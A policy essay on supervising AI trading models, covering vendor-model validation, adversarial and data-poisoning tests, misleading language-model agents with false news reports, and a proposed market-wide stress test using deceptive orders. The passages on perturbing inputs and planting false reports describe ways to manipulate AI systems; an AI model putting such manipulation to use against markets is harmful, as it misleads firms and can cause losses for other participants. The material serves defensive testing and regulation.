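A bank that buys a model from a vendor may not receive its code, weights or training data. The PRA still expects the bank to satisfy itself that somebody has validated the model to the bank's own standards, and to monitor the model's results. The Federal Reserve also considers validation important for vendor models, and says an outside party may do it. The survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that UK firms often rely on vendors' assurances.

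A customer can run a black-box test on a vendor's model without seeing inside it. If the model has 1,000 features, the customer could record the original forecast, then change each feature slightly, one at a time, and see how the forecast changes. This takes 1,001 forecasts for one case and about 10 million for 10,000 cases. The test would not work well if the model returned only "buy" or "sell", because most small changes would leave the answer the same. The vendor might also limit the number of forecasts or forbid such testing in its contract.

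An independent tester could examine the model once and report to all the vendor's customers, which would cost less than having each customer repeat the work. It would also be more useful for market stability, since the customers share the same weakness. However, a detailed report would help an attacker, so customers should receive the model's robust accuracy and worst-case loss but not the perturbations used in the test.

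If the vendor refuses all testing, the bank can assume that an attacker could make every forecast wrong. In the earlier example, that would mean 1,000 wrong trades an hour for four hours, so the bank would limit each trade to 125 shares, compared with 590 for the model it tested. The difference would give vendors a commercial reason to allow testing.

When a model keeps learning, a test result may be out of date after the next update. Suppose each weekly update lowers the desk model's robust accuracy by half a percentage point. Each drop is small, but after 20 weeks robust accuracy has fallen from 41% to 31%. At 590 shares per trade, the average loss under attack has risen from about €1,060 to €2,240 an hour. The PRA recommends tracking such small changes together, so that a model does not drift from the version the bank approved.

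The bank could automate the adversarial test and install an update only if it passes. If the update fails, the bank keeps the old weights until someone has found the cause. The bank should also test for data poisoning by adding simulated deceptive orders to a copy of the training data, training a second model on that copy, and comparing the two models' forecasts.

Agents that use language models are harder to test. An attacker can word a false report in many ways, and a budget such as "1% of displayed order size" doesn't apply to text. The budget could instead limit how many false items an attacker may post and on which websites. Wang and Saxena found that the wording of a false report can matter more than its claim, so a fixed list of fake headlines would be a poor test.

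If 300 independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. This result applies only to attacks of the same kind, and a different kind might succeed every time. The bank should also test the complete agent, including the accounts it can use and any limits outside the language model, because the damage depends on what the agent can do.

Regulators do not agree on whether such agents belong under model risk management. SS1/23's definition of a model includes qualitative inputs and outputs, so it seems broad enough to cover them. The new US guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, although banks must still decide how to control them. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* reports that the US regulators planned to request information on AI models, including generative and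 agentic AI.

Singapore's guidelines cover AI agents, and Tan reports that MAS will consult in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance on them. Lim (2026) reports in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* that MAS is also working with the industry on safeguards for agents.

### Traders outside the guidance

Many of the fastest traders are outside the scope of this guidance. According to the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), the final UK policy applies only to firms approved to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. This leaves out hedge funds and most firms that trade with their own money. A comparison of UK regulators by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists no new AI rules from the FCA, which supervises most of these firms under its existing rules.

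The US guidance is also for banks, and Canada's is for federally regulated institutions, which do not include most hedge funds. Singapore's guidelines have the widest scope, but a firm that trades only its own money may not need a licence there, and without one it might not count as a financial institution.

A sensible reason for treating banks more strictly is that a bank's failure can harm depositors and borrowers, while a trading firm's losses fall mainly on its owners and lenders. But a wave of selling does the same damage to the market whether or not the sellers are banks.

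Supervisors could reach some of these firms through existing trading rules, without a new model risk regime. Algorithmic trading firms in the EU and UK already write a yearly validation report, and a supervisor could ask them to include robust accuracy and worst-case loss in it. This request would not cover a hedge fund that sends its orders through a broker's algorithms if the rules place the testing duty on the broker alone.

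Banks that lend to hedge funds could also ask about adversarial tests before deciding how much to lend. They have reason to ask, because a fund that loses heavily may not repay. But a fund that objects can borrow from a less demanding bank, and no fund will want to reveal weaknesses to a bank whose own traders compete with it.

Exchanges might be better placed to run adversarial tests, since they already provide test systems in which members try out their algorithms. They could add deceptive orders to the simulated order book, and each firm would see how its system reacted without showing its model to anyone. However, a firm could use a different model in the test, so this would help honest firms find weaknesses more than it would catch careless ones.

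### Cost, gaming and technology-neutral rules

A bank may have hundreds of models, and its validators are already busy. According to QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services*, firms' comments suggest that present approaches to model risk may not be sustainable as AI spreads. Adding an adversarial test for every model would make these approaches even harder to sustain.

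However, most models do not need the test. A bank could restrict it to models whose inputs outsiders can change cheaply and whose errors could cost more than the bank is willing to lose. This would exclude most of the coding assistants and back-office systems that dominate surveys of AI in finance. The largest expense is probably a realistic simulation of how orders change the model's inputs, but the bank can reuse it for other models. For a small model, the bank could skip the test and accept a low trading limit, as with a vendor model it cannot test.

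A more serious difficulty is that developers can game the tests. If they know which attack the validators will use, they can train the model to resist it, and the model may then fail against a slightly different one. A model can also appear robust because the attack is poor, as Goldblum's LSTM did at first.

Validators can reduce this problem by choosing attacks the developers have not seen, including some prepared against other models, and by changing the attacks from year to year. They will still miss some weaknesses, so a good result should never justify removing position and loss limits altogether. Retraining a model to pass may also lower its normal accuracy, as it did in Nehemya's experiment with adversarial retraining. The bank may do better to accept a poor result and trade smaller amounts.

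Regulators and many firms think broad principles already cover such risks. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants at roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025 supported the PRA's approach and said it left them enough room to innovate. A careful validator could already use SS1/23 to justify every test described here.

The firms' support is weak evidence that the principles work against attackers, because firms prefer rules that leave decisions to them. Breeden wrote in April 2026 that some respondents to the Bank's 2022 discussion paper thought guidance or examples of best practice could help. The Bank planned to build on SS1/23 during 2026.

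Adding one sentence to SS1/23 could close much of the gap: where outsiders can influence a model's inputs, sensitivity analysis should include the most damaging changes they could realistically make. This sentence names no technology, so it would apply equally to a linear regression, a neural network and an AI agent. A required pass mark would be harder to justify, because nobody has published how accurate a real firm's trading model remains under adversarial attack, and firms would have an incentive to set an easy limit on the changes tested.

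For traders outside the PRA's scope, the FCA could add a similar example to its published examples of good and poor practice in AI, which it last updated on 1 December 2026.

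## Stress testing the whole market against misled models

A firm that has tested its own model can estimate its own losses from an attack, but not the effect on the market, which depends on how many other firms make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose ten firms trade the same share, and four of them rent the same price-prediction model from one vendor. If an attacker misleads a firm's model, that firm tries to sell £50 million of the shares at once. Each unaffected firm can buy up to £20 million at close to the current price.

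If the attacker misleads only one firm, the others can easily buy what it sells. If the attacker misleads all four of the vendor's customers, they try to sell £200 million, but the other six firms can buy only £120 million, leaving £80 million without a buyer near the current price.

| Misled firms | They try to sell | The others can buy | Left without a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50m | £180m | None |
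| 2 | £100m | £160m | None |
| 3 | £150m | £140m | £10m |
| 4 | £200m | £120m | £80m |
| 5 | £250m | £100m | £150m |

Each extra misled firm worsens the balance by £70 million, because the market gains a seller of £50 million and loses a buyer of £20 million. Validators at each of the four firms would probably have tested the case in the first row of the table and concluded, correctly, that their own firm's sale would hardly move the price. To test the case in the fourth row, they would have needed to know which other firms rent the model and how they trade.

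Ordinary stress tests of banks have a similar limitation. The authority chooses a severe recession or market fall in advance, and each bank calculates its losses in that scenario. This is a good way to check whether a bank has enough capital. But because the fall in prices is fixed at the start, the test leaves out any further fall that the banks' own sales could cause.

### How the first system-wide exercise worked

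In a market-wide stress test, the firms' reactions are part of the result. The Bank of England launched its first such test, which it calls a system-wide exploratory scenario, in June 2023 and published the results in November 2024. The Bank of England (2024) describes it as the first exercise of its kind in the world. Central banks had mostly studied the whole system with their own models, which can simulate interactions between firms but are less able to capture how firms behave under pressure.

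About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and asset managers. Together they accounted for more than 60% of trading in UK government bonds (gilts). The Bank also spoke to about 20 other firms, including non-bank trading firms.

The Bank gave the participants an invented crisis lasting ten business days. Geopolitical tensions suddenly worsen and a mid-sized hedge fund defaults. Gilt yields rise by 1.15 percentage points, which means gilt prices fall. The extra interest that investors demand on relatively safe company bonds rises by 1.3 percentage points. The Bank supplied a day-by-day story and figures for about 40 prices and rates.

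The first round began in November 2023, according to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario*. Funds, insurers and pension schemes worked out their losses for each day, then told the Bank what they would sell, buy or borrow, and why. The banks reported how much they would lend to these clients and how many bonds they would buy from them. Bank of England staff added up the answers and scaled them to account for firms outside the exercise. They also compared what each firm expected from the others with what the others planned to do.

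In the second round, the Bank told participants where their expectations clashed. It also made the scenario worse to reflect their combined reactions, and the firms then revised their plans.

The gilt market only just coped. Clients' sales used up 70% of the amount of gilts that banks were willing to hold before widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. Another £500 million of sales of long-dated gilts, a small sum for a market of that size, could have used up the rest.

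The market for sterling company bonds did worse. Firms wanted to sell about £7.5 billion of the relatively safe bonds within days, but banks were willing to hold only about £4 billion, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. Other buyers would have arrived too slowly to prevent a sharp fall in prices. Some sellers were fund managers with pre-agreed instructions to sell particular assets whatever the price. Such instructions work much like the fixed rules that turn a trading model's forecasts into orders.

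Many firms also misjudged one another. More than half of the fund managers thought they could raise cash in an emergency by borrowing more against their bonds. But according to the banks' answers, over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. The Bank's Lee Foulger (2024) explained in *The SWES*, a speech on the findings, that firms acting rationally on their own can together create a risk for everyone.

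The Bank was not testing firms individually, so none passed or failed. The results strengthened the case for a new facility through which the Bank can lend directly to insurers, pension schemes and similar firms if the gilt market breaks down. In response, the Pensions Regulator, which supervises workplace pension schemes, planned to explore better data on what schemes would sell in a crisis.

The exercise was not about AI, and its method would need large changes to work on trading models. The Bank acknowledged that it had to leave out some of the complexity of assets that trade at extremely high frequencies. The firms described their reactions a day at a time, whereas the 2010 flash crash unfolded within minutes.

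### The second exercise

The Bank of England launched its second system-wide exercise in late 2025. It covers private markets, which include funds that buy whole companies and funds that lend to companies in place of banks. The firms have joined voluntarily, and the Bank lists Apollo, Blackstone and KKR among them. The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026) puts the total at 46 firms.

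The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) covers five years instead of ten days. Disrupted supply chains and expensive energy cause a deep global recession, in which UK output falls by 4% and UK shares by 35%. Investors also mark down software companies that AI might displace, while hardware shortages slow the development of new AI models. But the scenario doesn't include an attacker or any failure of trading models.

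In October 2026, the first of the exercise's two rounds was nearly over. The Bank plans to publish its final report in early 2027.

### The call for an AI stress test

In January 2026, the Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank and the FCA carry out AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for "AI-driven market shocks". That phrase could cover a collapse in the value of AI companies, a criminal cyberattack that uses AI, or trading models that all go wrong together. Each would need a different test, because trading models may work properly while AI shares collapse, and a cyberattack can shut down a bank's payments without changing any price forecasts.

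The Bank was already familiar with the idea. Hall had told the Treasury Committee in October 2025 that a future system-wide exercise could use an AI-driven scenario once officials had thought of a suitable one. Hall warned that one successful model might dominate a market, and that a model might contain a flaw that appears only when conditions change. A test of misled models could start with an attacker who finds such a flaw first.

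Breeden, the deputy governor, replied to the MPs in April 2026, agreeing that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable for understanding AI but not promising a separate AI stress test. Breeden instead described three pieces of work. The Bank was analysing how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets, and would use the results in its wider stress testing. It was working to add AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests. The Bank and authorities abroad were also simulating markets in which AI agents might herd.

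The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed this as partial progress but was more critical of the Treasury, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee also asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

In October, Bloomberg reported that the Bank was considering turmoil caused by AI as a subject for its next system-wide exercise. The report, which Claims Journal carried as *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), cited sources who said the Bank was also considering other subjects and had made no decision. Officials were worried about herding by trading agents, weaknesses in companies' cyber defences and a bubble in AI shares.

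| Exercise or proposal | Main concern | Does it cover misled trading models? |
|---|---|---|
| First system-wide exercise, 2023–24 | Forced sales and scarce credit after a market shock | No |
| Private-markets exercise, 2025–27 | A long recession; AI affects company values | No |
| Treasury Committee's recommendation, January 2026 | Market shocks that AI causes | It could, depending on the scenario |
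| Bank's scenario analysis, April 2026 | Effects of AI on the economy and asset values | Apparently not |
| AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and failures of systems | Possibly, if an attacker corrupts a data feed |
| Simulations of AI agents, April 2026 | Herding | Partly: agents may herd without deception |
| Possible AI exercise, October 2026 | Undecided | Undecided |

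A cyber stress test could cover part of the problem. In 2022, the Bank ran one in which the data in a retail payment system became unreliable, and firms had to decide whether to keep making payments. A similar test could give trading firms a corrupted price feed, though it would leave out deceptive orders on an exchange.

### Simulated agents as a supervisory tool

Of the Bank's three projects, the simulations are the most relevant to misled models. Researchers might give all the agents in an artificial market the same underlying AI model, then repeat the run with several different models and compare how often the agents sell together.

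Breeden wrote that the work might also examine how to design the agents' objective functions, the formulas that determine what an agent tries to achieve. An agent that maximises profit alone may sell as fast as possible in a falling market. Its designers could instead make it maximise

profit − *k* × (shares sold while few buyers are waiting),

where a larger *k* makes the agent more reluctant to sell into a thin market. The difficulty is that a firm that chose a high *k* would bear the cost of selling slowly, while its competitors would enjoy much of the benefit. Firms would therefore have little reason to adopt such a formula unless a rule applied it to everyone.

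Simulations are easy to repeat and can be run without revealing any firm's secrets. The Bank could extend its herding experiments to adversarial risk by giving the agents false data in some runs and true data in the others, but no published plan includes this step. The agents, which researchers build, might also behave quite differently from the systems that firms use.

### Tests in other countries

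Authorities elsewhere have some of what such a test would need. The US Federal Reserve tests large banks every year, and in 2024 it added an exploratory analysis in which five large hedge funds fail at once. The Fed estimated how much the banks would lose, but did not ask hedge funds or trading firms how they would react.

In 2024, the European Central Bank ran a cyber resilience test in which 109 banks had to show how they would recover from an attack on the databases of their core systems. The same year, several EU authorities published a climate analysis of the whole financial system. They used their own models to follow losses as they spread between banks, insurers, pension funds and investment funds.

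The Monetary Authority of Singapore runs regular stress tests across the country's financial industry. Australia's prudential regulator began a system-wide exercise in 2025 to study the links between banks and pension funds. None of these exercises ran trading firms' models on false data.

### Designing a test with false data

No authority appears to have proposed such a test. The design below combines the Bank's rounds with the adversarial tests that a bank could run on its own model.

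The organisers would first write a false-data scenario. A spreadsheet of daily prices was enough for the Bank's first exercise, but a trading model needs the exchange's stream of order-book changes. The organisers could record the stream for several shares and add deceptive orders to a copy. They would keep the attack realistic by preparing a universal perturbation against a substitute model of their own and limiting the imaginary attacker's capital. Other scenarios could use a corrupted feed from a data vendor, or a false news report for agents that read text.

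Each firm would then run its real trading system on both copies in the test environment it already uses for new algorithms. It would report the orders the system sends, not just its forecasts. The unaltered copy is essential because some models would have sold even without the alteration.

One recorded moment would prove little, so the organisers would use many. Suppose three or more firms sell together in 5 of 1,000 moments with true data and in 20 of the same moments with false data. A difference of 15 is very unlikely to be chance. With only 100 moments, the organisers might see no cases with true data and two with false data, and they could conclude almost nothing from that.

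The orders would go to a shared simulator, a copy of an exchange that matches buyers with sellers and sends the new prices back to every firm. Without it, each system would trade against recorded prices, which no sale could affect. An exchange could host the simulator on its existing test system. The organisers would need to add artificial traders to represent everyone who had not joined.

Lenders and human managers react more slowly than programs, so the organisers would question them between runs, as the Bank of England did between its two rounds. In November 2026, the Bank warned that investors with large debts could pass stress back to the banks that finance them if they had to sell in a severe crisis. A test that covered only the first minute would miss this slower spread of stress.

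The ten-firm example shows why the rounds matter. Assume that every £10 million without a buyer lowers the price by 0.1%:

| Round | What changes | Left without a buyer | Total price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four misled firms sell | £80m | 0.8% |
| 2 | Two of the six buyers withdraw because the price has fallen by more than 0.5% | £120m | 1.2% |
| 3 | A fund with large debts must sell £30m because the price has fallen by more than 1% | £150m | 1.5% |

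The organisers would stop once another round changed nobody's plans. If they had stopped after the first round, they would have found only about half of the final fall.

They would need to measure both price and liquidity. For price, they could compare the largest fall with false data to the fall with true data at the same moment. For liquidity, they could record how many shares buyers were still seeking near the current price and how long that number took to recover. One further measure would isolate what tests of single firms miss:

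combined effect = fall when all firms run together − sum of the falls when each firm runs alone.

In the example, each firm's sale causes no fall when it runs alone, so the combined effect is the whole 1.5%.

Finally, somebody has to be able to act on the results. If the four firms in the example each cut their largest immediate sale from £50 million to £30 million, they would sell £120 million, exactly what the other six can buy. If one of the four instead switched to a model that resisted the attack, £10 million of sales would still have no buyer. If two switched, there would be no shortage of buyers. The organisers could also give the vendor the details it needs to fix its model, then repeat the test.

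It is less clear who could insist on these changes. Under existing EU and UK rules on testing algorithms, a supervisor could use a bad result to ask for a lower limit. But any of the four firms could reply that its own sale would have been harmless if the other three had not sold too.

### Would the results be reliable?

In the Bank's exercises, firms predict their own behaviour, and those predictions may be wrong. In the first exercise, many fund managers counted on loans that the banks did not intend to make. Clearing members, the firms that deal directly with clearing houses, also predicted increases in one kind of safety deposit that were typically nine times as large as the clearing houses' estimates. Running real trading systems would replace predictions with observed behaviour for the first seconds or minutes of an attack. Organisers would still have to rely on what people say they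 would do later, such as when they would switch a model off.

The simulator would also have to model timing closely. If market makers cancel their orders a few thousandths of a second before the misled firms sell, the price may fall much further than if they cancel just afterwards. No simulator will reproduce every delay between a firm's computers and an exchange, so the organisers could run each scenario many times with slightly different delays and publish the range of price falls. If the range ran from no fall to a crash, they would know that the outcome depends on the delays, but not how likely a crash was.

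Some firms may refuse to take part. The Bank does not regulate asset managers, so it could not order them to join the private-markets exercise (Reuters, 2026). Seventeen managers of private-market funds joined anyway, which is encouraging. But none of the participants is a specialist high-frequency trading firm, and the fund managers only have to describe what they would do. A trading firm would have to run the system its profits depend on. The firms with the weakest controls may also be the most likely to decline, which would make the market look safer than it is.

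In the UK, the FCA could ask the high-frequency firms it supervises to take part and use its powers to demand information if they refused. Hedge funds based abroad would be harder to reach. For its first exercise, the Bank scaled up participants' answers to represent missing firms. That works reasonably well for pension schemes, because many of them behave alike, but the organisers could not assume that a missing trading firm's model resembles any other firm's.

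Secrecy is a manageable problem because the models would never leave the firms' computers. The simulator would receive only orders, and competitors would see no more of them than they do on a real exchange. Someone who collected thousands of a firm's responses could still use them to train a good imitation of its model. The organisers should therefore limit the number of runs and delete the detailed records once they have checked the results.

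A firm might also submit a system that trades more cautiously than the one it uses. To check, the FCA could choose a past day, ask the firm to run the version it used then, and compare the simulated orders with those the firm sent to the exchange. The two sets would not match perfectly, but the comparison would show whether the system traded much more cautiously in the test than it had in the market.

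Published results could help attackers, especially if they named the shares or the vendor involved. The Bank plans to publish only findings combined across firms from the private-markets exercise. Organisers of a perturbation test could do the same, delay publication until firms had fixed the worst weaknesses, and never publish the deceptive orders. However, outside researchers could not then check the work. Giving a few independent experts access to the full results could reduce this problem, but it would also increase the number of people who might leak them.

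Results would also go out of date quickly. In October 2023, the starting date for the Bank's first exercise, hedge funds as a group were lending cash in the gilt repo market, where firms borrow against gilts for short periods. By the time the report came out 13 months later, they were borrowing about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if banks cut this lending by a tenth in a similar crisis, hedge funds might sell up to £5 billion of gilts, which would more than double the sales in the exercise. Trading models can change even faster, so a perturbation test would need to be quick enough to repeat, unlike the first exercise, which took 17 months.

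A sensible start would be a small pilot in which a few volunteer firms trade one share in the simulator, alongside models the authorities have trained, and face one kind of deceptive order. If the volunteers' systems ignored the false data or reacted in different ways, the authorities would have less reason to pay for a full exercise. If several of them sold at the same time, firms that had declined to join would find it harder to argue that the problem exists only in laboratories. The simulator would be useful even if nobody ever attacks a market this way, because a faulty data feed can mislead many models by accident.
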